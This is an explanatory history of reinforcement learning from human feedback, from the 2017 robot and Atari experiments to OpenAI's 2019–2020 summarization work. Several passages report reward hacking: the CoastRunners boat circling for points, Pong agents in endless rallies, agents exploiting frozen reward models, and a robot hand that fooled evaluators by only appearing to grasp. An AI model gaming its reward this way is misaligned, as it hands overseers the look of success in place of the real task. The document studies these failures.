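# Reinforcement learning from human preferences, from safety proposal to ChatGPT

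## Background on rewards, preferences and language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems on people's judgments of what the systems do. People compare two pieces of behavior or text and pick the better one. One neural network learns to predict their choices. A second network, which will perform the task itself, then trains to earn high scores from the first. Researchers at the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind brought the method to modern machine learning in June 2017. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, a chatbot it released in November 2022 that became a mass-market product.

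OpenAI and DeepMind both presented the 2017 work as safety research. OpenAI wrote in *Learning from human preferences* (2017) that "one step towards building safe AI systems" was to spare people from having to write goals down as formulas. At DeepMind, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) gave the same reason in *Learning through human feedback*, warning that a goal that is even slightly wrong could lead to dangerous behavior. Six years later, the usual description was different. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) introduced RLHF as a technique that makes large language models "easier to use and more effective". Both descriptions could be true, but they call for separate evidence. Explaining what RLHF was for and what it delivered requires some background, starting with the idea of a reward.

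### The goal specification problem

In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation and takes an action, such as turning a boat left in a video game or closing a robot arm's grip. The agent's policy is the rule that determines which action it takes in each situation. A reward function scores what happens, and over many attempts the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. The agent has no way of learning what the designer wanted but left out of the reward function.

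The goal specification problem is how to write down a goal so that a system optimizing it does what the designer meant. The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). In the video game CoastRunners, players race boats around a course, and most people would take the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the others. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would track the aim well enough, and trained an agent to maximize the score. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20% more than human players.

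The agent was working correctly. DeepMind (2020) later explained that the reward for hitting targets had changed which policy was best, so that going in circles earned more reward than finishing the race. The boat's behavior was harmless in a video game, but OpenAI drew the wider lesson that people often cannot specify exactly what they want an agent to do, so they use an imperfect measure that is easy to compute.

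For many ordinary tasks, even a passable measure of performance is hard to find. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the paper behind the two announcements, gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward would have to be some function of the robot's sensor readings, but nobody knows which function. A person can instead demonstrate the task and have the system imitate the demonstration or infer a reward from it. This fails when people cannot perform the task themselves, as with a robot that has many joints and a nonhuman body. They may still recognize a good performance, but an agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, and paying someone to grade all of it would be far too expensive. The central idea of RLHF is therefore to collect a modest number of human judgments, train a network called the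 reward model to predict them, and use that network to grade the agent.

### Why people compare instead of scoring

The obvious way to collect judgments is to ask people for a numerical score. A score between 0 and 100 carries more information than a choice between two items, which yields a single bit. Sorting the scores also produces comparisons, so it seems that asking for comparisons could never work better than asking for scores.

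Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this argument with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each task went to 100 people. Some gave numerical answers, and the others saw the same questions in pairs and chose the item with the larger answer. The researchers converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the mistakes in both sets. The people who compared did better and finished faster on all seven tasks. They were wrong 17% of the time about which of two pairs of cities lay farther apart, while comparisons derived from numerical estimates were wrong 46% of the time, which is close to guessing. Product taglines have no right answer, so the researchers counted disagreements instead, and the rates were much closer, at 29% for direct comparisons and 31% for those derived from numbers. Shah and colleagues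 infer that people do not compare two things by first scoring each in their heads.

People also use rating scales differently. Researchers at the University of Malta point out in *Ratings are Overrated!* (2015) that two users may find a device equally easy to handle, but one ticks "very easy" and the other "extremely easy". An average of their answers therefore reflects both the quality of the device and how each person uses the scale.

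However, people who compare outputs do not necessarily agree with one another more than people who rate them. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a machine translation study in which some participants rated single translations on a five-point scale and others chose between two. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Participants who compared translations were more consistent with themselves than those who rated them (0.51 against 0.40), but agreed with one another hardly more (0.24 against 0.23). After the researchers rescaled each rater's scores to a common average and spread, agreement among raters rose to 0.28, higher than for comparisons. Part of the advantage of comparisons, then, is that they avoid differences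 in how people use a scale, and rescaling ratings can also remove some of those differences.

A more recent experiment favors comparisons more clearly. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same 15 experts judge the same 150 Chinese paintings, both by comparing them and by rating them. On a measure of agreement from 0 to 1, the rankings from comparisons reached 0.80 and those from ratings 0.70, and the advantage held when the researchers equalized the number of judgments. But comparisons alone showed only where a painting stood among the others, so the researchers needed the ratings to set a scale for how good it was. RLHF has the same limitation, because picking the better of two answers doesn't indicate whether either is good.

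Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons over scores mainly because they found that people gave comparisons more consistently. On the evidence above, that was a reasonable choice, particularly for judgments by a single person, but comparisons do not reduce disagreement between people.

### From comparisons to a reward

A comparison is a choice, whereas reinforcement learning needs a number. The bridge between them is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every item has a hidden score, here its reward r, and that the probability of someone preferring item A to item B is

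P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Suppose a reward model gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. Then exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(1) is 2.72, and 7.39 divided by their sum, 10.11, is 0.73. The model predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer A. Equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Training compares these predictions with people's choices. The penalty for each comparison, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. If the person picks A, the loss is −ln(0.73), or about 0.31. If the person picks B, which the model gave a probability of only 27%, the loss is about 1.31. To reduce the average loss, the training algorithm adjusts the network to widen the gap between A and B in the first case and narrow it in the second. The second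 adjustment is stronger because its size is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the option the person rejected. Christiano and colleagues compare the result to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of who will win.

This formula depends only on the difference between rewards, so rewards of 12 and 11 give the same 73% as rewards of 2 and 1. The absolute level of a reward has no meaning, which is the mathematical form of the missing scale in the painting experiment. The formula also ranks all options in a single order. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three rewards can reproduce their choices. Nor does the formula distinguish noise from disagreement. When 73 of 100 people choose A, the best-fitting gap is about 1, whether all 100 slightly favor A and sometimes choose B by mistake, or 73 firmly prefer A and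 27 firmly prefer B. Lambert and colleagues list the premise that all preferences can be quantified and measured among the assumptions that RLHF inherited from older fields. They add that human preferences change with experience, while the mathematics of reinforcement learning assumes a fixed reward.

### How the method applies to language models

A language model begins as a base model, a network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). A base model continues the text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, because lists of questions also occur in its training text. Everything developers do afterwards to make the model useful and well behaved is called post-training.

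The simplest form of post-training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Paid workers, called labelers, write good answers to sample prompts, and the model continues training on these answers, still by predicting the next token. Because this is learning from demonstrations, someone has to write every example, and the model gets no information about which of its own answers are better than others.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labelers compare answers written by a model, and a reward model learns from these comparisons to score any answer to a prompt with a single number. The language model is then trained by reinforcement learning. It acts as the policy, choosing each next token based on the prompt and the text so far, and the reward model scores the finished answer. OpenAI used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) for this stage. After the reward model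 scores a batch of answers, PPO makes those that did better than expected more probable and the others less probable. It also limits how much any one update can gain from changing these probabilities, because large changes can undo what the model has learned.

The remaining danger is the boat race over again. The reward model has seen comparisons of only certain kinds of text, and its scores for anything very different are guesses. A policy that trains hard enough will find the guesses that happen to be high. Its score then rises while the real quality of its answers falls, which researchers call over-optimization. The common safeguard is a KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The quantity that the policy maximizes becomes

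score from the reward model − β × ln(p / q)

where p is the probability of the answer under the model in training, q is its probability under the model as it was before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Take an answer that scores 2 and has become twenty times as probable as it was at the start. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with β at 0.1 the deduction is 0.3 and the answer counts for 1.7. The penalty does nothing to correct the reward model's errors. It keeps the policy close to the sort of text on which the reward model has some evidence to go on.

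### Work before 2017

Most of these ideas are older than their use on language models, and several are older than the 2017 paper. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) had a human trainer teach a program to play Tetris by signaling approval and disapproval. The program learned to predict those signals and chose the moves it expected the trainer to approve of most. In a larger test, *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), volunteers had two keys, one for good and one for bad. Nine people trained Tetris programs, and nineteen trained a simulated car to climb out of a valley, a standard exercise called Mountain Car. By their third game, the Tetris programs cleared about 66 lines a game, when other learning programs could clear almost none. Some of those others went on to clear hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games, so human feedback made learning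 faster but led to lower peak skill. Knox and Stone also suspected, but had not tested, that trainers raise their standards as the program improves, which would change the meaning of a key press over time. Comparisons are less affected by that problem.

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), who worked on swarms of small robots, introduced rankings in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*. A robot demonstrates a policy, an expert ranks it against earlier ones, and the algorithm fits a scoring function to the rankings and uses it to look for a better policy to demonstrate. In a simulated maze, the robot reached its target after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 when the search used the rankings directly instead of a learned scoring function. The "expert" in this test was a rule that favored whichever robot came closer to the target or got there sooner. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer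 and Sebag, 2012) chose the demonstrations more cleverly and needed only a couple of dozen rankings on Mountain Car and on a test problem about cancer treatment.

Judging a whole performance takes time. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli instead had the judge compare pairs of short excerpts that started from the same situation and were often only ten steps long. On Mountain Car, learning from 50 well-chosen pairs worked as well as learning from more than 500 random ones. A program again stood in for the human judge, and the four test problems were small.

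These researchers gave practical reasons for their work. Knox and Stone wanted people who cannot program to be able to teach a machine, and wanted machines to learn from fewer trials. Akrour and colleagues worked with robots whose desired behavior no expert could demonstrate. In their 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues added the concern that advanced AI might pursue the wrong goal. They wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as that of Akrour's group, and described their main contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning and to far more complex behavior.

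## The 2017 experiments with robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues wanted real people to teach simulated robots that could move in dozens of independent ways, and agents that saw a video game only as pixels. A person will judge clips for perhaps five hours, a tiny fraction of the time these agents spend practicing. Most of the design choices in the 2017 algorithm address that difference.

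### Three processes at once

The policy and the reward model train at the same time, in three processes that run side by side.

1. The agent acts in its environment. The reward model scores each step, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total score.
2. The system cuts pairs of short clips from the agent's behavior and shows them to a person, who picks the better one.
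3. The reward model trains on the choices collected so far, and the updated version goes back to the first process.

The processes run without waiting for each other, so the agent keeps practicing while the person thinks. This also means that the reward changes during training. Christiano and colleagues therefore picked learning algorithms that tolerate such changes: trust region policy optimization (TRPO) for the robots and advantage actor-critic (A2C) for the games. Both belong to the same family of algorithms as PPO.

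The agent moves at random at first, and this stage provides a quarter of the comparisons in a robot task and the first 500 in an Atari game. New comparisons then become less and less frequent. The reward model needs a reasonable number of comparisons before the agent begins to rely on it, but it also needs new ones later, when the agent reaches situations that its random movements never produced.

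The researchers also removed clues that would have let the agent learn the task without human help. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen and did not signal to the agent when it lost a life or a game ended. In the robot tasks, they no longer ended an attempt early when the robot fell over.

### From two clips to a reward

Each clip lasts one to two seconds. The person can pick the left clip, pick the right clip, call it a tie, or say they can't tell which is better. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the system discards the "can't tell" answers.

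The Bradley-Terry formula needs one reward for each item, but a clip contains many steps (25 in an Atari game), and the reward model scores every step separately. Christiano and colleagues add up the scores in each clip and put the two sums into the formula. Suppose the reward model gives each step of the first clip 0.06 and each step of the second 0.02. Over 25 steps the sums are 1.5 and 0.5, and the predicted chance that the person picks the first clip is 73%. The person never indicates which moment led to the choice, but the reward model can still learn to score individual steps. If people keep choosing clips in which an enemy ship explodes, the easiest way for the model to predict those choices is to give a high reward to the steps in which ships explode.

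Adding up rewards assumes that people judge a clip by what happens in it. The instructions told labelers to do this ("Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip"), but people may not be able to. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) gives the example of one robot moving towards a goal and another moving away from it, at the same average distance. A viewer would prefer the first, but rewards based on distance could add up to the same total for both. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposed that people instead judge by regret, meaning how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best ones available. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reports that regret fits a set of real human choices better, but that most researchers still assume summed rewards, which are simpler to work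 with. To compute regret, the algorithm has to re-estimate the best possible behavior whenever the learned reward changes.

People also make plain mistakes. The Bradley-Terry formula allows for errors when two clips are close in quality, but it treats an error on an obvious pair as almost impossible. Christiano and colleagues assumed instead that on 10% of occasions the person answers at random. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, a follow-up that shares three authors with the 2017 paper, write this as

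adjusted P = 0.9 × P + 0.05

If the reward model assigns a 99.99% probability that the person will prefer one clip, and the person picks the other by pressing the wrong key, the loss without the adjustment is 9.2. The adjustment caps the loss at 3.0, so a single mistake does far less damage to the reward model.

The last component chooses which clips to show a person. The system trains three reward models, each on its own random sample of the comparisons, puts their outputs on a common scale, and uses the average as the agent's reward. It then draws ten times as many pairs of clips as it needs, predicts the person's choice with each model, and keeps the pairs on which the predictions differ most. If models trained on much the same comparisons make different predictions about a pair, those comparisons probably don't show which clip the person would prefer, so the person's answer should be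 more informative.

### Eight simulated robots

The first tests used eight standard tasks in a physics simulator called MuJoCo, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a four-legged "Ant" run. Each task has a known reward function, which the researchers hid from the agent and used to measure its performance. Labelers compared 700 pairs of clips per task, typically taking three to five seconds per pair. The researchers also ran each test in two other ways. In one, a program replaced the labelers and always chose the clip with the higher total true reward. In the other, the agent trained directly on the true reward.

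With 700 comparisons, the agents did nearly as well in all eight tasks as agents trained on the true reward, though their progress was less steady. With 1,400 answers from the program, they did slightly better than those agents, even though the program based its answers only on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward also gave credit for behavior that usually leads to success, so the agent got useful signals earlier.

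Human answers ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful, depending on the task, except on the Ant task, where people did clearly better. They were told to prioritize standing upright, which turned out to be a good way to teach running. The task's own reward function also had a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus worked less well.

Each human result comes from a single run, while the others are averages of five, and one of the paper's authors did the judging in two of the eight tasks. The instructions also came close to spelling out the reward function. For the one-legged "Hopper", labelers were told to prefer the clip in which the robot's center moved further to the right, and to break ties by its height. So the robot tests showed that people can convey a goal through comparisons when somebody has already stated it clearly. The backflip is better evidence on whether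 comparisons can convey a goal that nobody has managed to write down.

### Seven Atari games

The Atari games were harder. Labelers played each one for five minutes to understand it, then made 5,500 comparisons. When the program answered instead, 3,300 comparisons were enough to match or nearly match training on the true score in BeamRider and Pong. In Seaquest and Qbert, the agents came close to that level more slowly. In Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved a good deal but never reached it.

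In most games, human answers worked about as well as the same number of answers from the program, or slightly worse. Often they worked about as well as 40% fewer program answers. Christiano and colleagues attributed the difference to labelers' mistakes, disagreements between labelers, and their uneven pace of work, which concentrated the comparisons in some phases of training.

The clearest failure was Qbert, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid to change the color of its blocks. With human feedback, the agent never got past the first level, probably because a clip of Qbert lasting only a second or two is hard to make sense of. The clearest success was Enduro, a driving game in which players score by overtaking other cars. An agent that explores at random hardly ever passes a car, so it seldom receives any reward to learn from. People gave credit for any progress towards passing,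 and the agent trained on their feedback beat one trained by the same algorithm on the true score.

Leike and colleagues described the Enduro result as superhuman, and wrote that in Qbert and Breakout the system "failed to work at all". Their description of Breakout is harsher than the results in the 2017 paper, where agents reached a score of 20, or 50 with enough comparisons from the program.

A later comparison bears on how much of this was due to the feedback. Ibarz and colleagues repeated six of the games with a different learning algorithm, deep Q-learning (DQN), and compared their scores with those from 2017. Both sets of scores come from runs in which the program gave the answers.

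| Game | Christiano and colleagues, A2C, 5,500 comparisons | Ibarz and colleagues, DQN, 6,800 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 19 |
| Qbert | 13,000 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 1,200 | 1,000 |

The number of comparisons differs a little, but not enough to explain a jump from 0 to 1,600 in Enduro. Much of an agent's success or failure in a given game came from the algorithm that trained it. This makes the human advantage in Enduro look more modest, because people were making up for an algorithm that explored badly. In the 2017 paper, the agent taught by people did about as well as DQN trained on the true score.

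Human guidance could also do harm. In the follow-up, people labeling clips of Pong and Breakout cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent could then gain reward by dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of exploring dangerous rooms, people marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's own score does not penalize death, and the agent became passive.

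### The backflip

Robot tasks and video games with known rewards are useful for measuring performance, but they can be solved without human feedback. Christiano and colleagues therefore also taught three behaviors that had no reward function. A two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons. In Enduro, an agent learned to keep level with other cars after about 1,300 comparisons, though changes in the background disrupted this behavior. The third behavior, a backflip by the one-legged Hopper, became the project's best-known result.

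At first the Hopper twitched at random. A person watched two clips and picked the one that looked more like the beginning of a backflip, even if neither looked much like one. The reward model learned whatever distinguished the chosen clips, the robot started to do more of it, and the next clips were a little closer to a flip. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and do it again. By then it had practiced for about 70 hours in simulation.

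For comparison, researchers at OpenAI spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick. Their formula was

backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint effort + 0.05 × backward slide)

The formula rewards backward rotation, which a backflip needs, and its other terms favor rotating high in the air and with force. But it has no term for landing or for what a good flip looks like. The robot trained on it did flip, though OpenAI judged the result "a lot less elegant" than the flip learned from comparisons.

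This is one example, and the evidence for elegance is a pair of videos. The authors, who knew the system well, gave the feedback for all three behaviors themselves. Even so, the example is the project's best illustration of its central claim, that people can recognize behavior they would struggle to specify.

In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) taught the Hopper a backflip with 50 comparisons instead of 900. They let the robot explore by itself first, so that even the earliest clips showed distinct behaviors, and they recalculated the reward for all its past experience whenever the reward model changed. They also found that a two-legged walker trained on a hand-written reward earned the maximum score while using only one leg. With 200 human comparisons, they taught it to walk on both.

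Robotics researchers still use this approach. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) treats the kind of reward model used in 2017 as standard for learning robot behavior from preferences. In *LEMUR* (2026), two people each made 200 comparisons in under half an hour. One favored speed and the other favored calm, low-effort movement, and a simulated cheetah learned a range of compromises between the two. As in the backflip experiment, the people making the comparisons were the researchers themselves.

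### Which parts mattered

Christiano and colleagues removed the components one at a time to find out which were necessary, with the program answering the comparisons. Choosing questions by disagreement was the least reliable component, and in some tasks it made performance worse than choosing at random. Ibarz and colleagues later found no benefit from it and dropped it. Lee and colleagues saw a benefit when teaching a four-legged robot to walk, but none on simpler tasks.

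Using clips mattered much more, because the researchers would have needed far more comparisons to reach the same performance with single frames in the robot tasks. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame, so clip length was a tradeoff. Christiano and colleagues report that cutting clips below one or two seconds hardly saved the labelers any time, because people first had to work out what they were looking at. Assmus and colleagues found the same kind of tradeoff in a 2026 algorithm that learns from clips without a reward model, where clips that were too short or too long could hurt performance.

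The researchers also tried training the reward model on each clip's exact total reward instead of on comparisons. This worked much worse in the robot tasks, because the rewards varied so widely in size that predicting them was harder than predicting which of two clips had the higher total. In the games, neither approach was consistently better.

The most important test varied when the comparisons were gathered. In one version, the reward model learned only from comparisons gathered at the start of training. In Pong, some agents trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. They repeated the same sequence of shots in endless rallies.

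This is over-optimization, five years before ChatGPT was released. Clips from early training show clumsy play, and a reward model trained only on them captures only part of what makes play good. Leike and colleagues explained that the agent keeps exploring after the feedback stops, so it reaches situations where the reward model predicts too high a reward.

Agents can also exploit a reward model that has already helped to train a successful agent. Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs, froze them, and used them to train new agents from scratch. In three games (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye), the new agents found loopholes, and their predicted reward rose sharply while their true scores collapsed. In the ordinary version of the method, people soon see such a loophole in the clips and vote against it, and the reward model changes. Ibarz and colleagues saw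 lasting exploitation only when the feedback had stopped, so the protection depended on people continuing to judge clips.

### The hand that seemed to grasp

Continued feedback helps only if people can see what is wrong. OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to place itself between the camera and the object, because evaluators preferred clips in which it appeared to be holding the object.

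The robot hand's false grasp arose even though the evaluators answered honestly, the reward model predicted their answers correctly, and the agent maximized the reward. More comparisons from the same camera would have strengthened the error, whereas in Pong a person who kept comparing clips would have noticed the endless rallies and corrected them. Once someone had noticed that the grasp was false, the researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. OpenAI concluded more generally that the algorithm performs only as well as the evaluator's sense of what looks right.

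### What a run cost

Christiano and colleagues estimated the cost of training one Atari agent. Renting a machine with a single graphics processor for about a day cost about $25. Five thousand comparisons took roughly five hours of work, which comes to about $36 at the US minimum wage.

The advance was to make human feedback cheap. An Atari run lasted 50 million steps, or about 925 hours of play. At the same wage, paying someone to watch a whole run would have cost around $6,700 for one agent, and researchers usually need many runs. The labelers watched about five hours of footage, roughly half a percent of the total, and the reward model provided the rewards for the rest. Using short clips also saved time. In earlier experiments by Akrour's group, an expert ranked whole performances. The 2017 experiments gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times as much human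 time. At this price, learning a reward from preferences became practical for the most demanding agents of the day. Because labor and computing now cost about the same, Christiano and colleagues thought that further savings on feedback would bring diminishing returns.

The estimate covers only a single successful run. OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback*, a public release from August 2017, contained a reward model and a web page for judging clips in under 1,000 lines of Python, not counting the agents. Getting such a system to learn was harder. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Matthew Rahtz (2018) described rebuilding it as a side project, which took eight months instead of the planned three and cost about $850 in computing. For a couple of months the agents failed to learn, even though the reward model predicted choices accurately, because of faults in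 how the code rescaled rewards and pixels. Rahtz later reran settings that had once trained an agent to move a dot to the middle of a square, the simplest task in the project, and they worked in only one of three attempts.

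## From games to text summaries, 2018 to 2020

Other groups trained text systems on human feedback before OpenAI did. The 2018 study of translation ratings described earlier used its ratings to train a translation system, and others had tried similar methods on dialogue. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the 2017 method to a large pretrained language model. In *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI presented this work as a way to move safety techniques closer to "machines talking to humans".

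### One score for a whole text

An Atari agent acts thousands of times in a game, and the 2017 reward model scored every step. With text, the prompt is the situation and the whole reply is the action, so a summary is scored only once, when it is complete.

PPO then has to estimate how much each of perhaps forty tokens contributed to the score. It uses another network, called the value function, to predict the final score from the text so far. If the prediction rises after a token, PPO makes that token more probable in similar contexts, and if it falls, less probable.

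The 2017 agents began by moving at random, whereas GPT-2, the OpenAI language model used in the 2019 experiments, already wrote fluent English. The reward model began as a copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer that output one number. Because it started with what GPT-2 had learned about English, it only had to learn from the comparisons which texts people liked.

Labelers chose the best of four texts instead of the better of two, so that one reading of the prompt would cover more candidates. The Bradley-Terry formula extends to this case by dividing exp(r) for one text, where r is its reward, by the sum of exp(r) for all four. If the rewards are 2, 1, 1 and 0, the predicted chance that a labeler picks the first text is 53%.

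The KL penalty protects the fluency that the model starts with. Ziegler and colleagues give a formula for the policy that strikes the best possible balance between reward and penalty. It makes the probability of each text proportional to

probability under the starting model × exp(reward / β)

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either of two summaries, and one scores 0.2 higher. With β at 0.1, the researchers' value for news articles, the ideal policy writes the higher-scoring summary exp(2), or about 7, times as often as the other. With β at 0.03, their value for Reddit posts, it does so almost 800 times as often. A small reduction in β therefore lets the policy move much further from the starting model. At either value, a text that the starting model would almost never write stays rare unless its score is very high.

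Without the penalty, training for cheerful text produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". In two of the tasks, labelers judged only the style of the text, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic.

### The summarizers that copied

A version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) learned to continue book excerpts in a positive, happy way or in a vividly descriptive way. Each task needed only 5,000 human choices among possible continuations. Labelers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Collecting 20,000 choices instead of 5,000 made almost no difference.

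The researchers also tried rewarding happiness automatically, using a program trained to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. Labelers preferred the model trained on human choices to the one trained with this automatic reward 77% of the time. This supports the original argument for the method, since a few thousand human judgments guided the model better than the obvious ready-made measure of positive writing.

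Summarization was harder. The researchers used news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). After the model was trained on 60,000 human choices for each kind of text, labelers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. Ziegler and colleagues found these figures worrying. A simpler program that copied the first three sentences of the text beat the trained model in 55% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 60% on news.

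The model had mostly learned to copy too. It took whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% for news, though it skipped greetings and other useless openings. It may have copied because that was the easiest way to be accurate. The researchers told labelers to penalize false statements but didn't mention copying. They checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset, and 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate. A model trained by SFT on human-written summaries paraphrased more, but only 8 of its Reddit summaries and 19 of its news summaries were accurate.

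That doesn't explain why labelers also preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries, which the researchers considered accurate and better at conveying the main point. OpenAI concluded that labelers wanted to work fast and had started selecting any summary that copied. When choosing among four summaries, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with labelers less than half the time, while guessing would give 25%. Unlike the evaluators fooled by the robot hand in 2017, who could not see the depth of the scene, these labelers had all the information they needed, but the reward model still learned the wrong standard.

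The speed of the system made this hard to catch. As in 2017, people judged new outputs throughout training, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times during each run. Labels had to come back within about 30 minutes. By the time anyone identified a careless labeler, some of that person's choices had already gone into the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues planned to switch to collecting labels in large batches, with time to check each batch.

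Another failure came from a code change that accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, so training favored the texts that people liked least. Normally that would have produced gibberish, but the same error flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and the text stayed fluent. Since the instructions told labelers to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the prompt. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They suggested giving labelers a way to stop training, like the cord that lets any worker in a Toyota factory stop the production line.

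### Eighty contractors and a definition of quality

A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) returned to the Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, with larger models and much closer supervision of the labelers. Their models had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters and were in the style of GPT-3, OpenAI's next language model. Their filtered dataset held 123,169 posts, about two-thirds of them on relationships. They kept only posts whose human-written summary was 24 to 48 tokens long, to limit the effect of length on people's judgments.

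The researchers defined a good summary as one that faithfully conveys the post to someone who reads only the summary. They compared many summaries themselves, wrote instructions, and hired about 80 contractors to apply the same standard. During paid training, new labelers saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers paid them by the hour, so labelers gained nothing by rushing. Before reading the post and comparing two summaries of it, labelers wrote down what they thought each summary meant, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed if they had read the post first. Labelers could ask questions in a shared chat room and on video calls. The researchers dismissed the worst performers.

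The result was 64,832 comparisons. On a sample of similar summaries, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2019, because they are for choices between two summaries, where guessing gives 50%. But the gap between the labelers and the researchers had closed, because the researchers had trained the labelers to share their standard. The "human preferences" in this experiment were therefore largely the researchers' own, applied to more summaries than they could have compared themselves.

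The researchers used SFT on the Reddit users' summaries, fitted a reward model to the comparisons, and ran PPO for a million summaries, with β at 0.05. They held the reward model fixed during each PPO run, although the 2017 experiments had shown that agents could go badly wrong when feedback stopped. Between runs, however, they gathered more comparisons and trained a new reward model. More than 8,000 comparisons in the final dataset were between summaries by policies trained on the previous reward model, so the new one was trained partly on the kind of text that PPO produces.

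### A small model beats a large one

The researchers measured quality by how often labelers preferred a model's summary to the one written by the Reddit user. A score of 50% would put a model level with the human writers. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback scored 61%, while a model about ten times its size, trained by SFT alone, scored 43%. *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's post announcing the results, lists the larger model at 12 billion parameters.

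The 6.7-billion-parameter model did better still, at 70%, but length accounts for part of that. Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and training pushed the models towards the longest summaries the task allowed. The researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted each choice from the two summaries' lengths and the systems that wrote them, and estimated that the score would fall to 65% if the lengths were equal. Length also explained about a third of the gap between models of this size trained with feedback and those trained with SFT alone.

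Labelers rated each summary from 1 to 7 separately for accuracy, coherence, coverage of the important points and overall quality. Training on human feedback improved all four ratings, especially coverage. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained this way received a perfect overall score for 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the SFT model of the same size and 23% for the human-written summaries. OpenAI cautioned that this did not amount to human-level summarizing, since the Reddit users' own summaries were far from the best people can write.

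The same pool of labelers made these judgments and the choices used to train the models. Ziegler and colleagues had called this kind of test "perilous" in 2019, because a model can satisfy its labelers without doing what the researchers wanted. The objection still applied in 2020, but it was weaker because labelers agreed with researchers on 73% of the final comparisons, as often as they agreed with one another.

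### From Reddit to the news

Stiennon and colleagues also had the models summarize CNN and Daily Mail articles without further training, to test whether what the models had learned from Reddit carried over to other kinds of writing. The table below includes T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters that had been trained on news summaries.

| Source of the summary | Average length in characters | Overall quality, 1 to 7 |
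|---|---|---|
| 6.7B model, SFT on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7B base model | 142 | 4.60 |
| 6.7B model, feedback on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B model, SFT on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human-written reference | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, trained on news | 316 | 5.92 |
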